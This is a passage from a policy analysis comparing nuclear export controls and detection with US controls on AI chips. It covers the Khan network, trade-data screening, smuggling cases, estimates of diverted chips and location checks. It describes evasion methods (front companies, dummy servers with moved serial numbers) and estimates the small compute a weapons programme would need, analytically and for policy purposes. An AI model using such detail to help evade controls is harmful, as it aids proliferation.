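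Of the four programmes in the first table, two ended after discovery, both through military force. If half of all discovered programmes end, then at the model's rate of 0.5 attempts per decade, even perfect detection would leave 0.25 programmes per decade continuing. Raising the chance of detection from 80 to 90 per cent would stop another 0.025 programmes per decade. With detection at 90 per cent, stopping 60 per cent of discovered programmes instead of 50 per cent would end another 0.045 per decade, nearly twice as many.

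That second improvement could require anything from sanctions relief, as with Libya, to a war, as with Iraq. A refused export licence requires much less further action because the refusal itself stops the sale, though the buyer may then go to another seller.

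## Policing supply chains: where restriction and detection meet

Refusing a licence achieves little if the buyer can get the same goods by naming another customer or ordering from another country. Supply-chain policing aims to prevent this. Allison and Herzog list it among the alternatives to spending on detectors, but they also count software that finds suspicious patterns in trade data as a detection technology. Both descriptions fit, since officials can block a suspicious order and also use it as a clue.

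### What the work consists of

Much of supply-chain policing is paperwork. Under the NSG's dual-use rules, a buyer has to state what an item is for and where it will be used, and promise not to use it for a weapon. Officials consider that statement before they approve the sale, but few governments check on the item afterwards. *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005) reports that in 2000 only the United States regularly checked on licensed goods after delivery.

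Governments also keep watch lists of companies that have bought for weapons programmes. One is the US Commerce Department's Entity List. American exporters need a licence to sell listed firms many goods that other customers can buy freely. A listed firm can respond by registering a new company. According to *Proliferation Procurement Networks*, a bulletin from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, procurement agents often set up shell companies with bland names in trading centres such as London, Singapore and Hong Kong.

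Catch-all rules cover goods that are not on any control list. In 2003 Germany stopped a shipment of aluminium tubing to North Korea. The metal was weaker than the grade on the NSG's list, but German officials concluded that North Korea wanted it for centrifuge casings. Officials can use the rule this way only if they recognise what an ordinary-looking part could do.

Blackford also describes a case that got through several of these checks. A broker allegedly asked a French firm for triggered spark gaps, fast switches that can help set off a nuclear weapon, for a customer in Pakistan. When the firm said this would require a licence, the broker went to an American company and named South Africa, a destination that required no licence. NSG governments tell each other about formal refusals, but the French inquiry produced no warning because there was no application to refuse. American officials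 had received a tip and made sure the switches would not work. South Africa then let them go on to Pakistan.

### The Khan network

The best-known test of these methods is the network run by A. Q. Khan, which first bought centrifuge technology for Pakistan and later sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan and colleagues at a Pakistani state laboratory provided the designs and know-how. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, arranged production and shipping, and a few European engineers contributed technical skill. The Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* describes how operatives in Europe, the Middle East and Africa used front companies to trick legitimate firms into selling them parts.

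Libya first ordered 5,000 centrifuges and later raised the order to 10,000, according to *Exploring the use of ‘third countries’ in proliferation networks* (Salisbury, 2018). The network divided the manufacturing among several countries. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and frequency converters from imported European parts, and South African firms made piping and equipment for moving uranium gas in and out of the machines. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), made thousands of precision aluminium parts, about 15 per cent of the components the network planned to supply to Libya.

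Malaysia was outside the NSG, and its police concluded that SCOPE had broken no Malaysian law because the national licensing act did not cover the parts. Malaysia also had no Additional Protocol, which would have required it to report the exports to the IAEA. South Africa had an Additional Protocol, NSG membership and a non-proliferation law, but it still let a Spanish-made lathe suitable for making centrifuge rotors leave for Dubai. The lathe later turned up in Libya. In September 2004 South African police seized eleven containers of centrifuge equipment, but only after investigators abroad had told them about the factory.

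New laws can deal with Malaysia's problem. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have effective export controls. South Africa's problem was enforcement, which takes trained staff and money. The resolution sets no clear standard for enforcement.

Weak rules were only part of the attraction. Salisbury finds that the network's personal contacts in a country often matter as much, as does the country's level of development, since a country without good machine shops cannot make centrifuge parts however lax its laws. In a count of 122 cases of Iranian procurement that Salisbury cites, 38 involved China, 13 the United Arab Emirates and six the United States, compared with no more than five for Malaysia. Countries that look harder will find more cases, so these figures don't rank countries by how easy they are to use.

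Intelligence work ended the Khan network. Sanger and Bonner describe how the CIA penetrated the SCOPE factory and used satellites to follow five containers of parts to Dubai in August 2003. There somebody relabelled them "used machinery" and moved them to a German-owned ship, the BBC China. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* recounts that the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy on 4 October, and the authorities seized the containers. American and British intelligence officers approached the Malaysian police the next month, according to the *Malaysia Police Report into AQ Khan network* (2004). The seizure helped persuade Libya to give up its programme. It also led to the South African raid, where police found trunks of designs from Khan's laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

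By then, Khan's associates had been selling centrifuge technology for about 16 years, 11 of them after the NSG adopted its dual-use rules, so licensing had done poorly at finding the network. The CIA had been tracking Khan since the late 1990s, according to Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*, so intelligence had not done well either. Following a network for longer can reveal more members, but its customers keep receiving goods in the meantime.

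Controls may still have contributed to the network's collapse. Blackford argues that without controls, Iran and Libya could have bought from established suppliers and might not have needed Khan. Instead, they and North Korea relied on the same small group, so intelligence officers who infiltrated it learned about several programmes at once. A hundred separate legitimate suppliers would have been much harder to infiltrate. This is only one case, and undiscovered networks may be organised more carefully.

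### How buyers adapt

Procurement networks change when governments change their rules. Arnold (2017), in *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, argues that policymakers using supply-side controls give too little attention to what drives this adaptation, so they react to new methods instead of anticipating them.

How a network adapts depends partly on its resources. Salisbury cites the political scientist Justin Hastings, who found that transfers backed by a state's resources tend to avoid commercial hubs. A network that can use diplomats and government aircraft relies less on Dubai's freight companies. Better checks at commercial ports will therefore catch private brokers more often than the best-supported state operations.

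*Risky Business* (2022), from the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), finds that North Korea still depends heavily on intermediaries it trusts and on foreign suppliers, even for mundane items such as switches and relays. A front company is easy to replace, but finding another trustworthy broker or maker of a specialised part takes time. Analysts can exploit this by watching suppliers as well as buyers.

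### Searching trade records

The fullest public test of that idea is the two-year pilot project by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes how analysts used commercial shipping records that name the sender and receiver of each shipment. Searching by product code did little to help analysts find new suspects, because the codes are too broad to separate nuclear-related goods from similar ordinary ones.

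The analysts instead started with companies already known to buy for a weapons programme. They identified the foreign firms that had supplied those companies, then looked for other buyers in the same country that used the same suppliers. For Pakistan, 55 known buyers led to 3,080 new names.

The project also tried an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. Engineers trained it on a country's trade records after removing the shipments of companies reportedly linked to that country's weapons programmes. The model reconstructed ordinary shipments accurately and made larger errors on unfamiliar ones. Analysts then examined shipments whose reconstruction errors resembled those of known suspicious trade.

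| Method | Data searched | Flagged | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared suppliers, Pakistan | 36,000 shipments | 3,080 companies | At least 6 companies added to the Entity List |
| Autoencoder | 4.3 million records | 50 leads | At least 4 companies added to the Entity List |
| Improved matching to known companies, one batch | 6,179 shipments | 46 shipments | 2 false alarms |

The ten listed companies are the project's best evidence, although six of them came from the Pakistan study, which relied on slow work by analysts. One of the autoencoder's leads was a company about half an hour from an enrichment plant. It imported lathes, valves and measuring devices but had no visible presence online or in company registers. A manual search had missed it because it had no recorded trade with known suspects. During the project, the US government took action against two of the company's suppliers.

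According to the study's summary, automation also helped to identify twice as many potentially high-risk *entities* as manual work. In the detailed results, however, a model that allowed for misspelled names and changed addresses found up to twice as many *shipments* by companies already on the analysts' lists. It saved about 200 hours of work but performed poorly at finding new companies, so a network that often replaces its front companies would escape much of this kind of search.

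The outcomes are hard to turn into a success rate. Only 8 per cent of the autoencoder's leads and 0.2 per cent of the new Pakistani names are known to have reached the Entity List, but some of the others may also have been buying for weapons programmes. Arterburn and colleagues don't report how many listed companies their methods missed. The two false alarms in 46 seem to concern whether the software matched a shipment to the right company, which is much easier to judge than whether the shipment was for a bomb. The study also doesn't estimate whether any weapons programme stopped or slowed as a result.

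Other tests have tried to recognise the goods themselves. *Machine Learning Applications in Nonproliferation* (Withorne, 2020), from the Middlebury Institute, describes image classifiers built from 1,106 pictures, of which 905 showed at least one of four kinds of dual-use equipment and the rest showed none. The best classifier was about 95 per cent accurate. None of the four kinds was specifically nuclear, because the researchers could not find enough suitable pictures of the nuclear part they considered. The classifier also couldn't judge an item's material or size, which often determine whether it needs a licence. A customs officer might use such a tool to identify an unfamiliar machine, but would still need its specifications.

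Later research has used more kinds of data. *Learning Global Proliferation Expertise Evolution using AI-Driven Analytics and Public Information* (2023), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, combines nine public data sources to track where relevant expertise is developing. This could help detect a programme that buys little abroad, though growing expertise may be entirely peaceful. In banking, a paper by the trade-finance association ITFA (2025) still describes machine learning as a potential way to identify military and dual-use goods from past transactions.

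No published test appears to have measured how often current AI models find a real procurement network. These models are presumably much better than the 2021 tools at reading invoices and company records in many languages. But front companies can use the same models to write plausible invoices and build websites, so they could now easily fix the lack of an online presence that made one company look suspicious in the pilot.

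### Do controls make programmes easier to find?

An export control may force an agent who wants a machine tool to invent a customer, set up a front company or send the goods through a third country. Each lie may conflict with another record. For example, the claimed factory may not exist or may have no use for the machine. Without the control, the agent could order the tool openly, and the order would look like thousands of others.

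These small risks add up. If a hypothetical programme needs 20 controlled purchases and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the overall chance of exposure is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). Real purchases are not independent, since one agent may handle all of them, but the number of purchases still matters.

The same arithmetic supports the main objection, which Kemp drew from the history of centrifuges. If controls push the programme to make most of its equipment at home, so that it needs only five controlled purchases, the chance of exposure falls to 23 per cent. Arterburn and colleagues themselves say that trade data are promising for countries that lack the capacity to build a programme on their own.

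How often this happens is disputed. *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan* (Albright, Brannan and Stricker) calls it a misperception that countries build nuclear weapons largely on their own. *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation* (Boureston and Russell) says that all nine nuclear-armed states had some outside help. Getting help doesn't prove that a country needed it, but North Korea still needs foreign switches and relays, which suggests that complete self-sufficiency is difficult even for an experienced programme. For now, the case that controls help detection seems the stronger one for most countries, though weakest for those with advanced industry.

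The Allison–Herzog equations show how much the answer could matter. In the middle case, a control that slowed enabling technology by 10 per cent would delay the point where proliferators pull ahead from year 4.4 to year 4.9. If the control also made buyers easier to catch and added three points to the detectors' score, that point would move to year 5.2. If it instead drove production indoors and lowered the score by five points, proliferators would pull ahead at year 4.3, slightly earlier than with no control at all. The three- and five-point changes are invented, and nobody has measured the real effect.

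### 3D printing as a test case

Discussions of domestic production now often include 3D printing (additive manufacturing), in which a machine builds a part in layers from a digital file. Allison and Herzog suggest that printing centrifuge rotors from maraging steel, a very strong alloy, may let a programme avoid needing some conspicuous industrial facilities. The programme could also import printers and metal powder, which have many civilian buyers, instead of specialised parts.

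Engineers have demonstrated something more modest. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes a pump impeller that a Slovenian nuclear power station installed in 2017. Engineers printed it without the original drawings, so missing drawings do not always prevent someone from copying a part. But a centrifuge rotor has to be thin, finely balanced and strong enough to spin at very high speed, and Stimson notes that the quality and reliability of printed materials are still difficult to demonstrate. Neither Stimson nor Allison and Herzog report that anyone has run a printed rotor in an enrichment centrifuge. A national laboratory could largely determine whether printed rotors work by making some and spinning them until they failed, but it would have good reason to keep the results secret.

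Existing export controls cover 3D printing mainly where it overlaps with other controlled technologies, and Stimson considers the remaining gaps critical. The NSG's rules cover the technology for making listed items as well as the items themselves, so sending a design file for a centrifuge part abroad should require a licence. But customs officers can't inspect an email, and Blackford argues that enforcement against such transfers has to rely heavily on the threat of prosecution.

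Making parts domestically also predates 3D printing. The lathe that reached Libya through South Africa was meant for this, and it was a large, expensive machine on the NSG's control list. Printing would probably reduce suspicious purchases but not eliminate them, because a programme would still need the printer, suitable powder and equipment to finish and test the parts. Stimson points out that printers can keep detailed digital records of what they make. Inspectors could use these records at declared factories, but people running a secret workshop would presumably turn them off or hide them.

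### One budget for both

Supply-chain policing both restricts and detects, so a government that divides its budget between restriction and detection will undervalue it under either heading. Officials who count it as restriction may ignore what a blocked order reveals about a hidden plant, while those who count it as detection leave out the delay to the buyer. The government could therefore favour buying sensors or adding items to a control list over hiring people to investigate orders, even where the investigators would do more for both aims.

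Some of the most promising improvements are fairly cheap. NSG governments share refusals but don't routinely share approvals of dual-use exports. If one country approves a lathe and another approves maraging steel for the same buyer, neither may realise that the buyer now has two of the things it needs to make centrifuge rotors. Sharing approvals would help officials connect the two purchases. Blackford also proposes that suppliers report certain dual-use exports to the IAEA, which would give inspectors a reason to visit particular sites. Companies may object to revealing their customers, and governments may not trust every NSG member with the information.

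The two aims still conflict when officials find a suspicious shipment. If they stop it, they deny the programme the goods but warn the network. Following it may lead them to the plant, but the programme advances if they lose track of it. American officials avoided the choice with the spark gaps by letting useless ones through. That is much harder with ordinary steel, or when officials learn of the order only after the ship has sailed.

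Investigators also have limited time. Smugglers of AI chips use front companies and third countries in much the same way, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security has to police both trades with the same staff.

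## Field evidence from controls on AI chips

The largest current test of restrictions on AI is the American effort, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Preventing nuclear proliferation is a small part of its purpose, and China has had nuclear weapons since 1964. But chip smuggling leaves more evidence than the trade in centrifuge parts, because there are millions of chips and journalists can interview the sellers.

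AI chips carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and developers link thousands of chips to train a large model. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips in dispute. Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rule restricted chips by their arithmetic speed and by how fast they exchange data with other chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes how Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with roughly the arithmetic speed of its best chips but slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, tightened the limits, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. Sales to companies headquartered in China also needed licences,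 wherever the chips were going. The Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) then extended controls on chipmaking equipment, including some that foreign firms make with American technology.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as a worldwide tiered licensing system for chips, with controls on some model weights. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing limits. It announced in May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in July it dropped the H20 licence requirement.

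On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials now review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. An American laboratory must test each shipment in the United States before export. Tariffs on chips of the same performance rose at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Chips made in Asia therefore presumably incur the tariff when they enter the United States for testing.

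The January rule also caps shipments of each product to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. That is not far below the best estimate of all the computing power smuggled there by the end of 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security most recently tightened the controls with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers unusually likely to let chips reach China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule also covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms, and it formally removes the diffusion rule, which the bureau says was never enforced.

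The policy has been reversed too often for researchers to measure the effects of a steady one. A Chinese company planning a data centre in 2025, for example, could have faced a ban on the H20 in May but not in August.

### Routes through Southeast Asia

In congressional testimony (*Written Testimony*), Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS says there is no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. He cites industry sources who saw large H100 operations running by early 2024. The timing makes sense because Chinese companies could legally buy an H800 until the second rule and had little reason to pay a smuggler.

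The largest prosecution so far began in March 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company claimed to be the final user. A shipping firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent many of them to China, including at least $510 million worth over a few weeks in April and May 2025. No court has yet tested these allegations.

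When the manufacturer's compliance staff came to audit the purchases, they allegedly found thousands of non-working replica servers set out in a rented warehouse. Before a separate inspection by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them onto the replicas.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added another defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that some of the technology was diverted for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of the new defendant's companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar.

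Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. In an earlier Florida case, a firm called Janford Realtor, which had never sold any property, allegedly sent 400 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand before investigators stopped its next two shipments, according to the department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in an investigation in which authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Prosecutors announced those pleas on the same day that Trump approved the H200, according to The Wire China's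 *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the problem. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denies having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and says that no company can stop smuggling alone.

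Jensen Huang did not tell the committee how many chips had been diverted. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers finding that out the most important purpose of the hearings. McGuire also recounts the history of Megaspeed, which would have looked odd to any licensing officer. The company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after the rules tightened and four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore company. It had no customers or experience, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper.

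### How many chips reached China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which would imply a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, so it also used press reports on the number of sellers and the size of their deals.

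*Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, has since made a broader estimate of chip smuggling using two methods. On the export side, it adds up the chips in known allegations, lowers the figure to allow for claims that may be false or exaggerated, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each handles. It then averages the two results.

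| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based its resale calculation on the CNAS method.

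The most important input to Epoch AI's estimate is the share of smuggling that comes to light, which it puts at about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The plausible range is 10 to 80 per cent, and the low end implies a total eight times as large as the high end does. Two cases, the server manufacturer's and Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations. Epoch AI treated them as separate in April, but the December indictment connects them, so some servers may be counted twice.

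Trade statistics provide a partly independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the server manufacturer's case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large on a single route makes the lowest estimates hard to believe.

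All of these figures exclude chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, cited reports of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand this way (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Renting such chips was generally legal before November 2026.

### What happened to China's computing power

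If the central estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is a serious leak, but China still had much less computing power than the United States. By Epoch AI's count, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent, including Chinese-made chips, to China.

Nvidia meanwhile lost much of its Chinese market. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has overtaken it as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. *Escape Velocity*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum, estimates that Huawei's revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

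Beijing caused part of that shift. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese regulators barred companies from buying the H20 and another reduced-performance Nvidia chip, apparently to help domestic chipmakers. Nvidia therefore lost sales because of both US and Chinese restrictions.

Huawei's growth started from a low base. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's most powerful chip is about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

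The best Chinese models, however, trail the best American ones by only months, while China's lag in computing power is about two years. The United States has about seven times China's share of computing power, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, sevenfold growth takes about two years. Chinese developers must be making up most of the difference in other ways, such as using more efficient methods, renting chips abroad, or learning from models that others have released.

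Export controls do not explain all of China's remaining lag either. Private investment in AI is about 12 times higher in the United States than in China, according to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?*. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. A lack of chips may cause some of that shortfall by limiting how many customers a company can serve, but China would probably have trailed in investment even without controls. Chinese chips also run on weaker software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as buggy, unstable and poorly documented.

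The clearest sign of a direct effect comes from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's training of a new model. The controls were meant to cause this kind of delay, but this is a single case and the report doesn't give the delay's length.

### Did the controls buy time or build a rival?

Supporters of the controls point to how far Huawei trails Nvidia. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up and that the United States should keep its restrictions. Critics reply that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Every Chinese company that could no longer rely on Nvidia had a reason to buy Huawei's chips and help fix their software, and the revenue paid for better chips. Some American policymakers therefore favour selling China good chips to keep customers away from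 Huawei.

Both arguments have some merit, but Huawei's revenue is weak evidence for the second. In 2017, five years before the controls, China adopted a national plan to lead the world in AI, and it has backed the plan with large state funds. Demand for AI chips also rose sharply worldwide after 2023. Huawei would have grown without the controls, and nobody has estimated by how much.

The two readings lead to different forecasts. Futurum expects China to become independent in AI chips in 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. They disagree mainly about high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Futurum thinks Chinese producers will catch up in about 2028, while Epoch AI doubts they can make enough before 2030.

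If the shortage lasts, controls further up the supply chain will be a large part of the reason. Smugglers can put a server in an unmarked box, but a lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, is large and needs regular service from its maker. Futurum notes that China's leading chip manufacturer has no access to the most advanced of these machines and has to print each layer in several passes with older ones. As with centrifuges, the best things to control are those with few makers and no easy substitute. McGuire expects Congress to pass a bill that would ban further sales of lithography machines to China by the Dutch company ASML.

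Smugglers also raise the price of controlled chips, which resell in China for one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges, according to Epoch AI. CNAS (2023) estimated that the computing performance a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, a buyer who refuses to pay the mark-up waits between 14 months and two years for the legal price of the same performance elsewhere to fall enough to offset it. In Sytsma's terms, this delay is the window the control provides, though buyers who can afford the higher price don't have to wait.

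### Chips compared with nuclear goods

| | Nuclear goods | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Few for whole enrichment plants, many for dual-use parts | Very few designers and factories |
| Quantity | Small numbers can matter | Millions a year |
| At a border | Fissile material is radioactive, but most equipment looks ordinary | A controlled server looks like any other |
| Use from a distance | Impossible | Easy |
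| Who sets the rules | 48 governments by consensus | Mainly the United States |
| Law in the buyer's country | Resolution 1540 requires export controls everywhere | Selling controlled chips is legal in China |
| Ageing | A 1960s centrifuge design still works | Newer chips soon make old ones uncompetitive |

The greatest advantage of chip controls is that the chips have few producers. The United States can change its rules in a day without persuading 47 other governments, and it did so several times in 2025. This also makes the policy easier to reverse than one set by a group that decides by consensus.

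The number of AI chips makes smuggling hard to police, because no inspectorate could follow every chip by hand. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling equals only about 3 per cent of the world's stock of AI computing power. Broadcom alone shipped around 800,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, compared with the 466,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved to China in 2024 and 2025 combined.

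Chip controls can also work despite more leakage than nuclear controls can, if their purpose is to stop a rival from training the most advanced models. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips in one place, so a smuggler who delivers 400 does little harm. Nuclear controls have much less room for error, because a programme needs to obtain a complete set of centrifuge drawings only once, and a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a weapon.

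Customers can rent AI chips in another country without any goods crossing a border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. The nuclear trade has no equivalent, because anyone renting a centrifuge abroad would need its owner to handle the uranium. The November 2026 rule is meant to address remote use by requiring data centres to check who their customers are and who owns those customers, much as banks must do to detect money laundering.

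### Checking where the chips are

One response to smuggling is to add detection to export controls. Investigators already have a rough version of the IAEA's material accounting. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia's own catalogue of the company's sites covered about 86,000, leaving more than a third unaccounted for. A discrepancy of even a few per cent at a reprocessing plant would alarm an IAEA inspector. McGuire wants investigators to do the same count for every data centre that Nvidia's customers supplied in Southeast Asia.

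Counting servers works only if inspectors can tell real ones from fakes. In the case with the dummy servers, the replicas had to look real but didn't have to run. If half the servers in a warehouse are dummies, an inspector who picks ten at random and switches them on has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. Serial numbers are much weaker evidence because smugglers can copy them, and Allen cites a news investigation in which they did so before inspections.

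A more ambitious proposal would check a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server nearby. The server would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign the number with its own secret digital key and return it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a correct reply within 5 milliseconds, counting travel both ways, shows that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip that replied this quickly to a server in Singapore could not be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away, because no relay or false address could make the signal travel faster.

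This check can confirm that a chip is where its owner claims, but a slow reply could be due to a congested network, and a chip without an internet connection will not reply at all. Officials would have to decide how long a chip can go without replying before they treat it as stolen. Smugglers might also extract keys from chips they control. Nvidia has its own monitoring system, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told senators would help to detect and prevent smuggling.

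Location checks should still improve on current practice because, as Epoch AI points out, smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can reconstruct earlier shipments, but by then those chips are in China. A weekly automatic check would warn investigators within days. It would not help with remote use from China, because a chip rented in Malaysia, for example, stays in its permitted location.

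### What a weapons programme would need

American officials connect chips with weapons of mass destruction. The November 2026 rule lists making such weapons more effective among the dangers of advanced AI, and the Florida indictment alleges that China wants AI for designing and testing them. But China already has nuclear weapons, so slowing its AI industry does not prevent proliferation there. Japan and South Korea, which have the industry to build nuclear weapons if they chose to, can buy the best chips without a licence.

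A bigger difficulty is that running an existing model takes far fewer chips than training one. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and uses 100 billion of them for each token, or fragment of a word. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each training token, and running the model takes two for each token it reads or writes. Training on 30 trillion tokens would then take about 5,800 H100s three months.

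A secret weapons programme might have the finished model process 100 million tokens a day, as much text as 750 long books. Two or three H100s could do the arithmetic, but holding the model in memory would take a few more chips, so in practice the programme would use one server with eight H200s. That is about one chip for every 700 used in training, and one for every 80,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought to China.

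Eight chips would cost about $200,000 at the price implied by two of Epoch AI's cases, or $400,000 if a smuggler charged double. Kemp estimated that a small centrifuge plant would cost $20 million, so even at the smuggler's price the chips would add only 2 per cent. The smallest case in Epoch AI's table involves a college student with six older chips, which could run some capable models.

The programme might not need to buy chips, because it could rent computing power instead. The new rule on remote access requires a data centre to get a licence only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The rule covers customers based in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Iran and North Korea. Other American sanctions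 restrict business with Iran and North Korea, but a front company elsewhere that rented one server would be far below the rule's limit.

Even a programme that ran a hundred times as much text through the model, with many AI agents working on design problems at once, would need only around 230 chips, less than a third of the limit. Chip controls would become a real obstacle if the programme wanted to train its own large model, but it has little reason to do that while it can download capable ones.

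The controls could still have an indirect effect by delaying the models that such a programme would download. If they delayed everything that helps proliferators, in every country, by six months, R(10) in the Allison–Herzog model would fall from about 0.40 to 0.38 in the fast case with a constant attempt rate. This overstates the effect, because much of what helps a proliferator does not depend on AI chips, and because the delay lasts only until a developer somewhere publishes the weights of a model that is good enough.

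## Model weights: rules, leaks and the lag of open models

To run a capable AI model, a secret programme needs the model's weights as well as a few chips. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Others, including several leading Chinese developers, publish theirs. How long a restriction on AI can hold back a proliferator therefore depends largely on how soon somebody publishes, leaks or reproduces a model as good as the restricted one.

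### A file that nobody can recall

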